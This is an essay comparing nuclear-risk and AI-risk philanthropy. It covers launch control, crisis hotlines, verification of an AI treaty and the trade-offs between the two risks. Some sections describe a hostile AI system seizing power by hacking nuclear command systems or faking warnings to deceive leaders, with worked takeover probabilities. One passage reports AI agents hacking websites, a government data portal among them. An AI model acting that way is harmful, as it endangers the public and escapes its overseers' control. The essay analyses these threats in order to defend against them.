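The other main argument doesn't depend on training anyone. If nuclear war would make countries less willing to cooperate on AI, then any project that prevents nuclear war also reduces AI risk. Four things have to be true:

1. The project makes nuclear war less likely.
2. The war would otherwise have come early enough to affect how people develop powerful AI.
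3. It would have reduced cooperation, or made developers less careful.
4. This would have made an AI catastrophe more likely.

A nuclear specialist knows most about the first step, but the dispute has mainly been about the third. One of Aird's reviewers thought that even a limited nuclear exchange between China and the United States would make cooperation on AI very hard. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly argues that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, and so more likely to rush to build powerful AI and less likely to consider pausing.

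Aird wasn't convinced. He expected little cooperation on AI even without a war, so there might not be much to lose. He also noted that countries founded both the League of Nations and the United Nations after terrible wars. He considered a nuclear exchange between the United States and China at least five years before anyone built transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly). He thought there was more than a 20 percent chance that, after two months of research, he would expect such an exchange to increase cooperation between the two countries. He didn't understand why others were so sure of the opposite and wondered whether motivated reasoning was partly responsible, though he warned that people should be slow to accuse others of bias. A commenter on *AI takeoff and nuclear war* reached a similar view for a different reason, suggesting that survivors might fear dangerous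 technology more than they feared one another.

Two institutions are not much evidence. The League failed to prevent the Second World War, and soon after the United Nations was founded, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The winning side led the creation of both institutions, whereas a nuclear exchange might leave two damaged enemies. These objections weaken Aird's examples, but they don't show that war would reduce cooperation. It is reasonable to think harm is more likely while giving real weight to the possibility that he is right.

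The second step is also complicated by the possibility that rapid progress in AI could itself cause a nuclear war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains that governments might see a rational reason to attack, or might mishandle a fast-changing situation. In a discussion of the *Nuclear weapons problem profile* by 80,000 Hours, one commenter weakly guessed that AI-related causes might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years. If that is right, many of the possible wars would happen when powerful AI was already close, leaving little time for new institutions to form. Reducing AI risk would also be one way to prevent nuclear war.

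We can combine these steps in a rough calculation. Aldred gives the chance of nuclear conflict as about 1 percent a year, or 9.6 percent over ten years. Suppose a project cuts that ten-year chance by a hundredth of its value, and that a nuclear war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 15 percent. The project then reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 21,000. If the best AI project could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a hundredth of its value for the same money, the nuclear project would reduce AI risk by a little under 5 percent as much.

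| Chance that war would reduce AI risk by 5 points instead of raising it | Nuclear project's share of best for AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0% |

For the share to reach 10 percent, a war would have to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to nearly 22 percent, or the nuclear project would have to be more than twice as effective against nuclear risk as the AI project is against AI risk. The second is possible, because Todd reported that nuclear security received perhaps only $30 million in philanthropic funding, so some very good projects may be unfunded. If a nuclear project reduced nuclear risk by ten times the proportion by which the AI project reduces AI risk, its AI share in the first row would be about 46 percent.

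All these figures except the annual chance of conflict are invented, and no data could establish how much a nuclear war would change AI risk. The figures still show where supporters need evidence, because a large AI benefit requires both an unusually effective nuclear project and some confidence that war would make AI more dangerous.

### Rivalry between great powers

Supporters could instead argue that nuclear and AI risk share a cause in rivalry between great powers, which may increase AI risk even without a war. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that growing tensions between the United States, China and Russia worsen the risks of nuclear war, extreme pandemics and superintelligent AI. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund therefore tries to reduce these tensions and help countries cooperate.

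In a comment on Todd's post, Toby Ord said that his published estimates of nuclear and other risks hadn't included the ways a catastrophe can add to other risks, such as the effects of coming close to nuclear war even if it never happens. A country that expects an attack may hurry to build military AI or refuse to share information about accidents. If so, people who count only the wars a project prevents will underestimate its benefits for AI safety.

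This benefit depends on the kind of nuclear project. A more reliable warning system could prevent an accidental war while leaving the rivalry unchanged, so its benefit for AI would depend on the four steps above. Regular talks between American and Chinese experts could build trust and contacts that would help with AI even if there was never going to be a war. The warning system might therefore do more to reduce nuclear risk, and the talks might do more for AI safety. A funder who says both are valuable because great-power conflict is dangerous still has to rank them separately for each goal.

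Founders Pledge made strengthening diplomatic channels one of its priorities for 2025, and wrote that reducing great-power competition was "more important now than ever". This implies that the work helps substantially and matters more than it used to, but not that it reduces AI risk more than alternatives such as talks about AI itself. Longview, which advises donors, has funded this more direct approach through a grant from its Emerging Challenges Fund for discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. These talks are a natural alternative if nuclear diplomacy is meant to lead to cooperation on AI. Nuclear talks could still do better if officials refused to discuss AI or needed to build trust on an older subject first.

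### Whether the grants match the argument

In 2024 Vasco Grilo questioned whether existing nuclear grants were a sensible way to reduce extinction risk. He was a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, but wrote in a personal capacity. He estimated the annual risk of human extinction at about 6 in a trillion from nuclear war and 1 in 100,000 from AI. He concluded that AI had about 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar already spent on the problem, and that donors who cared about extinction should choose AI.

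Critics disputed several of his numbers. One asked whether anyone could make 170 billion predictions with that much confidence and be wrong only once. Another objected that he had estimated the chance of extinction after a global food shortage from how long mammal species typically last, which is weak evidence about what happens in a famine. A third argued that he had mixed government and philanthropic money. Governments spend far more than philanthropists on nuclear risk, but they won't pay for campaigns to change their own policies, so a small amount of private money might achieve a lot.

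Carl Shulman agreed that nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but thought that Grilo had missed most of the long-term harm. A war between Russia and NATO could destroy Western economies and their supply of computer chips, leaving China to dominate the world as powerful AI arrived. He thought this would greatly increase the chance of a permanent dictatorship. War could also disrupt international cooperation or lead countries to release biological weapons.

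Grilo replied that, if this was the concern, the grants should look different. He had counted $15.3 million in nuclear grants influenced by funders aligned with effective altruism. Most seemed designed to limit the near-term damage of a nuclear war, especially from nuclear winter, rather than prevent a permanent dictatorship. Someone with that goal might learn more from studying how a small AI disaster would affect later AI risk, or find that supporting democracy in China was more effective than trying to keep China from becoming dominant after a war. Grilo also guessed that most routes to a permanent dictatorship didn't involve a major catastrophe.

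Lewis applied the same test to the rankings of animal charities, and Aird had given an example from nuclear work. Suppose the worry is that a hostile AI system might use nuclear weapons to take over. Persuading political leaders not to launch would then do almost nothing, while changing the size and design of nuclear forces might help. Working on the AI system, or on other weapons it might use, could be better.

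Grilo's test is good, but his evidence about the grants was limited. Of the 31 public descriptions he found, 26 were no longer than a paragraph, which makes it hard to judge why someone approved a grant. The test counts against people who defend these grants by their effects on AI without asking which nuclear grants would have the largest such effects, but not against a funder who chose a project only to prevent deaths from nuclear war.

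Shulman thought that philanthropists could usually do more, both for people alive now and for the future, by working on risks other than nuclear war. He had favoured spending less than 1 percent as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin. Exceptional nuclear projects might still compete, but he considered them extremely scarce and expected any project that good to look excellent for saving present lives too. On his view, nuclear war matters a great deal for AI, but most nuclear projects are not among the best ways to make AI safer. He based this on a comparison of the two causes but gave no detailed estimates. Donors can also use his reasoning as a simpler test, because a nuclear project that needs a speculative AI benefit to look worthwhile is probably not one of the exceptional projects he had in mind.

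The one nuclear grant that Grilo clearly thought was worthwhile supports the training argument, because he credited it with helping the recipient become a researcher in AI strategy. But he picked out this single success afterwards, so it doesn't show how often such grants lead to AI careers.

### Recent claims by nuclear experts and funders

In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) argues that AI governance urgently needs nuclear experts, because they know how to manage escalation and build norms between rivals. He suggests that they help AI companies improve their safety policies, invite company staff to policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic meetings, and draw lessons for AI from controls on nuclear exports. He concedes that nuclear governance may not transfer well, because AI is harder to contain than nuclear technology, states don't control it in the same way, and nobody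 has reliable tools for verifying an agreement. He also notes that catastrophic events helped bring about nuclear disarmament efforts, which fits Aird's suggestion that disaster can sometimes lead to cooperation.

Jones claims that nuclear experts would help substantially, but he doesn't compare them with experts from other fields. That comparison could matter, because the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on ideas such as product-safety regulation and responsible innovation. He also proposes that nuclear experts spend time on AI. If he is right, a donor who cares about AI should pay for that time, and needn't fund more nuclear research in the hope that some of it will carry over.

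Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* makes a narrower case for its grants. As of 2026, it presents work on nuclear deterrence, arms control and how AI and other new technologies affect both as a way to reduce nuclear danger. It does not claim that nuclear work is among the best ways to improve AI safety in general. Longview has separate AI and nuclear teams, with six and four grantmakers respectively at the start of 2026, and offers donors separate funds. This makes it easier for each team to compare a project with others that serve the same cause, though donors must still decide how much to give to each fund.

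Longview and Founders Pledge also helped to found a group of nuclear funders, which Carnegie Corporation of New York describes as supporting work on immediate and long-term nuclear dangers. According to Longview, the group's first call for proposals attracted nearly 500 applications. The group found more than $68 million in promising proposals and funded $5.4 million, or about 8 percent of that amount. Supporters can therefore argue for nuclear work without claiming any benefit for AI, because projects that funders already consider promising on nuclear grounds are far short of money.

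## Projects that address AI and nuclear weapons together

Some projects directly address risks that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. For example, a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch limits what AI systems may do and closes off one way for a nuclear war to start. Supporters can more easily explain how such a project might reduce both risks, because its benefits don't depend on someone using their skills and contacts years later. It may still reduce each risk less than a specialist project would with the same money.

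### Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law enacted the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and control. None of these measures includes a way for one country to check another's systems.

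The best-known case for a human check is a Soviet false alarm described in Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an early-warning system indicated, at its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had instructions to report an attack at once, but he did not, and the alarm was false. Nazir and Imtiaz think a report would almost certainly have led to a Soviet strike. Nobody can test that, because other people would still have had to believe the report and act on it, but a fully automatic system would have had nobody to doubt the alarm.

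It is usually right to doubt an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. About 99 percent of its alarms will be false. If officers pass on 5 percent of the false alarms to their leaders, the leaders will receive a false alarm about once every 55 years.

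Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but officers come to trust the system so much that they pass 60 percent of them on to the leaders. The leaders will then receive a false alarm about every 46 years. This system is slightly more dangerous than the old one, even though it produces fewer false alarms and a human still makes every decision.

A pledge to keep humans in control does not ensure that they exercise independent judgement. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Converging Risks* (2026) that a person "in the loop" may simply approve whatever the machine recommends, especially under time pressure. Operators can also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, and some ignore good advice after a visible failure. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, identifies three main factors in the level of risk: the role of humans, whether an AI system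 becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack over defence. A pledge about launch authority does not address the last two.

Pledges may also forbid something that nobody was planning to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, and that AI instead raises the risk by driving arms races, causing miscalculation and speeding up events. It mentions a King's College study in which language models decide, in hypothetical scenarios, whether to acquire nuclear weapons or when to launch a full strike. If no government will give a model that power, we can't learn much from such simulations about machines starting wars. They may be more useful as a warning about advice, since an officer could consult a model that tends to recommend escalation. To find out whether such advice matters,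 researchers would need to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without the model and compare their decisions.

At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, participants described eight ways of using AI in the nuclear enterprise, from maintenance to decision-making. They considered AI in research much less risky than AI that advises on launch. One panellist argued that slow responses can help calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. The US Department of Defense had adopted an "AI-first" strategy that presents adoption as a race. So a government could keep its promise about the launch decision while AI shortened the time available to make it.

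The Federation's proposals from the roundtable would do more to change practice than a general pledge. The Federation suggests testing operators and AI together rather than the AI alone, and requiring a new review before a tool built for a supporting task, such as maintenance, is used for a more sensitive one. Congress could require reports on the most sensitive uses. A pledge doesn't contain such rules, though it might help officials win support for them.

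For reducing nuclear risk, the main alternative to the human-control project is work that gives leaders more time and better information, whatever technology they use. The strongest form of the human-control project includes some of this work, so it could help substantially and might be close to the best option. For reducing AI risk, the alternative is independent testing and control of the most capable models. Private companies develop most of these models, and a promise about military launch procedures doesn't affect how they train or release them. It also wouldn't restrain an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. Human-control pledges might make later agreements on AI easier, but present evidence supports only the claim that they help reduce AI risk, not that they are among the best ways to do so.

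### Crisis channels

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the 1967 Middle East war. In *Christian Ruhl on why we're entering a new nuclear age*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Ruhl explains that the line began as a teletype link and now works more like email by satellite. It has never been the red telephone that many people imagine. Ruhl, a nuclear specialist who has worked at Founders Pledge, says that after an accidental nuclear detonation, for example, one government could use the line to tell the other that it was a mistake.

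China has a poor record of answering such hotlines. In 2001, after an encounter with Chinese fighter jets, an American spy plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. US leaders tried repeatedly to reach their Chinese counterparts, who didn't answer. More recently, a Biden administration official said that hotlines to China had "rung kind of endlessly in empty rooms". Neither example explains why nobody answered. Ruhl suggests that philanthropists fund a study of Chinese attitudes to hotlines, along with unofficial talks about how both sides could use them.

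In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the newest channel, a line for AI incidents, and to begin a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. According to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, the two governments described the agreement in similar terms but used different names. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House used "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to that wording.

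Before US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent travelled to the November talks in Shenzhen, Mint reported in *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that his aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and opening a direct channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet there on 18 and 19 November. Both leaders wanted a channel, but on 17 November, two months after the announcement, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that it had found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked what would count as an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

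Such a channel could reduce both risks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if a similar incident affected sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, since neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation could prevent military retaliation. The sender could use the same message to tell the receiving country to disconnect systems or look for copies of the agent, which would help limit an AI catastrophe.

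For this to work, the country responsible has to notice that its system caused the incident, decide to admit it and send a message in time, and the other country has to answer and believe the message. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the whole process works 33 percent of the time. If China answers only 20 percent of calls, the figure falls to 8 percent. Persuading officials to answer might then do more good than better equipment. AI could also reduce the time available. Ruhl worries that machine-speed fighting could squeeze a two-week crisis into two hours.

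The hardest step may be convincing the other government that an intrusion was an accident, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also have a reason to call it one. Suppose officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that the other government would claim an accident after 90 percent of accidents and 60 percent of attacks. Hearing the claim should raise their estimate of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. If the other government also hands over computer records that it could produce after 90 percent of accidents but forge after only 10 percent of attacks, the records alone would raise the estimate from 50 to 90 percent. The two countries therefore need to agree in advance on what evidence to keep and share.

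Of the projects considered here, crisis channels have the strongest case for helping with both risks, because one message can serve both purposes. But there are strong alternatives for each risk. For nuclear risk, getting governments to answer their existing crisis lines would cover many dangers unrelated to AI. For AI risk, testing models before release could prevent an incident rather than explain it afterwards. *Converging Risks* describes cooperation between national AI safety institutes as particularly promising in the short term, and Bessent's list also includes sharing test methods.

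Crisis channels plausibly help substantially with both AI and nuclear risks. They could even be among the best options within a small set, such as diplomatic projects between the United States and China, but nobody has shown that they are among the best of all the ways to reduce either risk. Donors also have to consider what governments will pay for themselves. Private money may do more for unofficial talks than for an official crisis line.

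### What AI agreements can borrow from arms control

Countries that distrust each other can make agreements if each can check what the other does. After decades of nuclear arms control, there are people who know how to negotiate inspections, define what the inspections cover and deal with suspected cheating. Using that experience for AI seems sensible, and this is part of Jones's case for involving nuclear experts.

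In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explains why nuclear material is unusually easy to control. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the cores of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can account for all the relevant material in a country and check that none has gone missing. They also know in advance how much would matter, since the International Atomic Energy Agency sets a threshold, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

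People who want a similar system for AI usually propose counting computing power, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Panda thinks this comparison has serious limits. A model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods, so no threshold of computing power clearly separates dangerous models from safe ones. Private companies make and own much of the hardware, whereas states have always monopolised the material in weapons programmes.

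Unlike the plutonium threshold, any threshold on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power required for some dangerous ability halved every year, a limit that only just prevented it today would have to fall to about 3 percent of its original level within five years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

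Secret violations may also be harder to detect. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces. Even then, analysts disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon, and President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb. Training a powerful AI model leaves no such traces, and a company or government might use the model privately for months before anyone else knew what it could do.

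Some methods should transfer better. Chips are physical objects and the largest data centres are hard to hide, so countries could declare these data centres and let inspectors count the chips inside. Negotiators can reuse procedures for handling disputes and protecting secrets during an inspection. They might also learn from the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed to go without nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda thinks it would be hard to find an equivalent that satisfied the countries leading in AI, those close behind and those with little AI of their own.

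Governments may not want such an agreement yet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Participants at the Federation's roundtable doubted that anyone could create an AI version of the whole nuclear system, and preferred to start with small agreements and regular talks between experts. But reliable verification could make a treaty more attractive, so waiting for governments to ask for verification might be a mistake.

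Adapting these methods to AI does little for nuclear risk, because learning to count chips in a data centre doesn't make it easier to count warheads. The project would have a nuclear benefit if it also produced tools for nuclear inspectors, such as AI that sorts satellite images, which the Federation considers one of the safer uses of AI in this field. Otherwise, the best alternative for reducing nuclear risk is direct work on a replacement for New START, the expired US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons.

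For reducing AI risk, the best alternative to a joint project is verification designed around chips and models from the start. Nuclear experts could contribute to that work as one source of advice among several. Verification could substantially reduce AI risk if a treaty became possible. Most such projects offer at most a small benefit for nuclear risk, so a funder should usually judge them as AI projects.

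### Protecting arsenals from a hostile AI system

Aird argued that the danger of an AI system using nuclear weapons to seize power calls for different measures from the danger of leaders choosing to use them. He suggested changes to nuclear forces meant to make it harder, or impossible, to detonate many weapons against cities. He had hardly thought about the AI scenario and wasn't sure it deserved attention.

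Measures that restrain leaders help against a hostile AI system that tries to deceive them, but not against one that bypasses them by hacking the systems that control weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* lists cyber-attacks on nuclear arsenals and AI-generated disinformation as separate ways in which AI could raise nuclear risk. A false warning or a faked message might persuade leaders to launch weapons that the AI system couldn't launch itself, so leaders who insisted on checking the evidence would be an important defence.

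To prevent direct control, armed forces could keep critical systems off outside networks, require people to perform physical steps before a launch, or store some warheads away from their missiles. The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment as part of a programme to modernise all its nuclear forces, which is expected to cost nearly $1 trillion over ten years. Some proposals would use commercial systems of uncertain reliability in the new equipment, which gives security specialists a good reason to get involved early. The Federation also suggests using AI to find weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do. Panda adds that checks on the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons will need to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command and control.

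These measures are valuable for nuclear risk even if no AI system ever tries to seize power, because foreign governments and criminals can also hack computers, and accidents can happen without an attacker. The benefit for AI risk depends on whether a hostile system would have options other than nuclear weapons. *Converging Risks* describes how such a system could carry out cyber-attacks, manipulate information, acquire money and copy itself onto vulnerable computers.

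Suppose a hostile AI system has four independent ways to take over, one of which uses nuclear weapons, and each has a 50 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 94 percent. Protecting the arsenal completely would lower this to 88 percent, a reduction of about a fifteenth. If each way had only a 10 percent chance of working, the same protection would lower the overall chance from 34 percent to 27 percent, a reduction of about a fifth.

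| Chance that each method works | Takeover risk, arsenal exposed | Takeover risk, arsenal fully protected | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 27% | 21% |
| 25% | 68% | 58% | 15% |
| 50% | 94% | 88% | 7% |

Blocking one method matters less as the AI system becomes more capable. Work on preventing AI systems from becoming hostile, or on keeping them contained, makes all four methods less likely, so it is the natural alternative to compare with protecting arsenals as a way to reduce AI risk. Aird reached a similar judgement without the arithmetic, though he thought that protecting arsenals could still have a place in a varied set of defences, particularly once funders had funded the better opportunities.

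Better protection against hacking and unauthorised launch could well reduce nuclear risk substantially. It might be close to the best option in a country with weak safeguards, but much of the information a donor would need to judge this is secret, and only governments can carry out most of the work. The arguments support the claim that it also reduces AI risk, but perhaps not that it is among the best ways to do so.

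### Limiting the damage after a first nuclear strike

Ruhl's priorities show how a nuclear specialist might spend the same money without considering an AI benefit. Most effort currently goes into preventing nuclear war, and he wants philanthropists to put more into limiting the damage after the first nuclear weapon goes off. This includes stopping a limited war from growing, ending it quickly, protecting civilians and preparing for nuclear winter. He compares these measures to the seatbelts and airbags in a car.

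Ruhl argues that the largest nuclear wars would be disproportionately worse than small ones, so most of the expected harm comes from them. Measures that keep a small war small could prevent much of that harm, and few funders pay for them. Prevention may also be getting harder. When he gave the interview, estimates of China's arsenal had risen from about 220 warheads in 2020 to about 500, with projections of up to 1,500 by 2035. That would turn a standoff between two large nuclear powers into one between three, which complicates negotiation and military planning.

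A commenter objected that large wars may be rare enough to cancel out their greater harm. Deaths in past conventional wars roughly follow a power law, with the density of wars with x deaths proportional to x<sup>−2.6</sup>. Multiplying by x gives the expected deaths at each size, proportional to x<sup>−1.6</sup>. The commenter concluded that spending on wars 1,000 times as deadly should be 0.00158 percent of the spending on the smaller wars.

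That figure compares equally wide ranges of deaths, such as 10,000 to 11,000 and 10,000,000 to 10,001,000. The second range is so narrow for its size that hardly any war would fall into it. If we compare wars that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people with wars that kill between 10 million and 100 million, we have to add up the expected deaths across each range:

$$\int_{a}^{10a} x \cdot x^{-2.6}\,dx \;\propto\; a^{-0.6}$$

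Raising *a* by a factor of 1,000 then reduces expected deaths to about 1.6 percent of their original level, 1,000 times the commenter's figure. The larger wars still account for much less expected harm than the smaller ones, so the objection has some force. But nobody knows whether nuclear wars follow the same pattern, and the commenter acknowledged that nuclear wars probably grow much faster than conventional ones. The calculation also leaves out how neglected each problem is, which was an important part of Ruhl's case.

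Damage limitation could backfire if leaders become more willing to fight because they expect to survive. Expected harm is the chance of war multiplied by the damage, so a programme that halves the damage does good overall unless it at least doubles the chance of war. A civil defence programme seems fairly unlikely to do that.

These measures would do little against a hostile AI system that wanted to keep fighting. Governments end wars by bargaining with or reassuring an opponent, and *Converging Risks* points out that an AI system acting on its own might not respond to either. Preparations for feeding people could be more useful. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters faced a serious shortfall in 2025, after its main funder shifted towards AI safety. Its co-founder David Denkenberger wrote in an appeal on the EA Forum that he believed further funding for resilience was competitive with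 AI safety, even if powerful AI was close. One of his reasons was that AI might cause disasters.

This resembles the claims that worried Lewis, since a group already committed to preparing for nuclear winter was now comparing its work favourably with AI safety. But Denkenberger and colleagues had published a comparison of the two before the funding fell, so the argument wasn't simply a response to losing money. Stored food or emergency crops would help people survive an AI-caused collapse of electricity or trade, but would be much less useful if an AI system took control and kept it. A donor assessing the claim would need to know how likely each kind of disaster is.

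Ruhl's and Aird's concerns do overlap on the size of arsenals. If countries had far fewer weapons ready to fire, the largest possible war would be smaller and a hostile AI system would have less to use. The shared benefit is real because the same physical limit produces both effects. But such cuts are among the hardest changes to achieve now that China is expanding its forces, the United States is modernising its own and New START has lapsed.

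### When reducing one risk increases the other

Smaller or less accessible arsenals could make war between governments more likely, even if they protect against a hostile AI system. AI can help armed forces find weapons that a rival has hidden. A country with few weapons, or with warheads stored away from their missiles, might therefore fear losing them all in a surprise attack. In a crisis, it could rush to ready its weapons, or use them before they were destroyed. Hiding the weapons better would reduce this risk but make them harder for inspectors to count.

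Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects create a more direct conflict. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists describes how such threats could arise before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Leaders who believe, even wrongly, that a rival's technology is about to give it a permanent lead may feel pressure to weaken their own safety rules, spy on foreign laboratories or disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure. A credible threat might persuade the rival to slow down, but it might also lead to attacks on power stations and data centres that the rival's armed forces depend on, which the rival could interpret as the start of a war.

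Suppose a policy of threatening sabotage reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years from 10 percent to 9 percent, but raises the chance of nuclear war from 9.6 percent to 11 percent. If a nuclear war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, as in the earlier example, the added risk of war cancels about 0.07 points of the benefit. The policy then lowers AI risk by 0.93 points and raises nuclear risk by 1.4 points. It is worth adopting only if an AI catastrophe would be more than about 1.5 times as bad as a nuclear war.

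Someone who cares mainly about AI might accept that exchange, and someone who works on nuclear risk might not, but neither could honestly call the policy good for both causes. In the combined-value test, the policy's nuclear share is negative, so its AI benefit has to make up for the nuclear harm.

Restrictions on selling advanced chips are less dramatic but raise similar questions. The Federation accepts that the restrictions can limit how capable the most advanced models become and how widely they spread. If the restrictions slow the country that is behind, the leading country may feel able to take more care. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks with China. But the country facing restrictions may decide it is in a struggle it must not lose, and respond by working faster, smuggling chips or becoming less cooperative on nuclear weapons.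 Allegations of chip smuggling were already adding to tension before the November talks.

The same policy could therefore raise or lower AI risk, even considered alone, depending on which response is stronger. *Converging Risks* doesn't estimate the size of these effects, and doing so would be hard. A funder could at least look separately at whether restrictions slow dangerous AI, whether they make the restricted country hurry, and whether they worsen relations between nuclear powers. A project that avoids worsening those relations, such as better security for AI models, may be a safer way to slow dangerous AI somewhat.

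Inspections can conflict with security too. To verify an AI agreement, outsiders need access to data centres and perhaps to models. Each visitor or connection gives spies another chance to steal a dangerous model, and inspections of nuclear facilities carry a comparable risk of revealing weaknesses. Arms control negotiators have dealt with this by restricting what inspectors may see, but a copy of an AI model is much easier to carry away than a warhead.

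### Whether interacting risks need shared remedies

*Converging Risks* is the fullest recent case for considering these dangers together. The Federation of American Scientists produced it with funding from the Future of Life Institute, after workshops that drew more than 300 people from AI, nuclear policy, biosecurity and other fields. *Converging Risks* argues that specialists working separately can miss failures that spread from one field to another. For example, an attack on an electricity grid could disable the AI that an army uses for surveillance, and the army might mistake the loss of surveillance for enemy action.

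The Federation organises its argument with a standard formula from national security:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat covers who or what might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the damage if they succeed. The Federation uses the formula to find places to intervene rather than to calculate exact risks, but simple numbers make it easier to see what happens when two risks share a factor.

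Suppose badly secured military networks are a vulnerability for both nuclear and AI risk, and a project that reduces this vulnerability by 10 percent lowers both risks by 10 percent. If, for the same money, one specialist project could reduce the AI threat by 30 percent and another could reduce the consequences of nuclear war by 30 percent, the shared project would do a third as much as the best project for each risk. Its shares of best would add up to 0.67, so a donor who valued the two best projects equally should choose a specialist. If the specialists could achieve reductions of only 15 percent each, the shares would add up to 1.33 and the shared project would be better. The formula is the same in both cases, so the interaction between the risks can't settle which project is best.

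Because risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability, reducing either one makes reducing the other less valuable. If total risk is 100 units, halving the threat removes 50, and then halving the vulnerability removes only 25. People planning work on AI and nuclear risk should therefore know what the others are doing, or both groups may spend too much on protection against the same danger. They can plan the work together without any single project having to serve both goals.

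The Federation's proposals fit this reading. It doesn't expect any single measure to remove the risk, and it recommends several layers of defence, each covering gaps in the others. Some are general, such as training government staff to evaluate AI, and others are specific to models, computer networks, biology or nuclear crises. The conclusion identifies the areas where policymakers have the most influence, but it doesn't rank projects by how much risk they would reduce per dollar. A supporter could cite *Converging Risks* to show that a joint project might help with both risks, but the Federation doesn't claim that such a project is near-best for either.

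It also offers policymakers five questions for judging a proposal. The first is whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI, or an AI system itself. Launch pledges and crisis channels mainly concern the first two, because they depend on officials who want to avoid a war. Keeping weapons off a network can also stop an AI system that has no wish to avoid one. If a supporter of launch pledges says they reduce the risk of AI takeover, we can ask how a pledge would affect a system that ignores it.

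## What evidence should earn credit for a second benefit

Supporters of a crisis channel between nuclear powers may tell a funder that it would also reduce AI risk. A good project may go unfunded if the funder ignores a real benefit, and money may go to the wrong project if the funder accepts an inflated estimate from supporters. The evidence to ask for depends on how strong the claim is.

| Claim about AI risk | Evidence that should earn credit for it |
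|---|---|
| The channel helps | A mechanism, and a reason to think the good effects outweigh the bad ones |
| It helps substantially | An estimate of how much |
| It is near-best | A comparison with specialist AI projects |

A project's supporters can often easily explain how it could produce a second benefit. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argues for a hotline to use when AI systems go wrong. In one scenario, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. This scenario shows that a hotline could help. To call the help substantial, a supporter would also have to estimate how often such incidents will happen, how often a call would get through and how much harm it would prevent.

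### Naming the second goal in advance

Supporters should name the second goal, and an indicator of progress towards it, before anyone estimates the benefit. Otherwise they could assess the project against ten causes and report only the best result, which would inflate the estimate even if each assessment were honest. For a crisis channel, the goal might be to limit the damage from AI incidents that cross borders, and the indicator might be the share of unannounced test messages that reach a qualified official in the other country within an hour. If the claim is that nuclear work prepares people for AI careers, we can ask which specific skills or contacts we want them to gain, as Aird does in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*.

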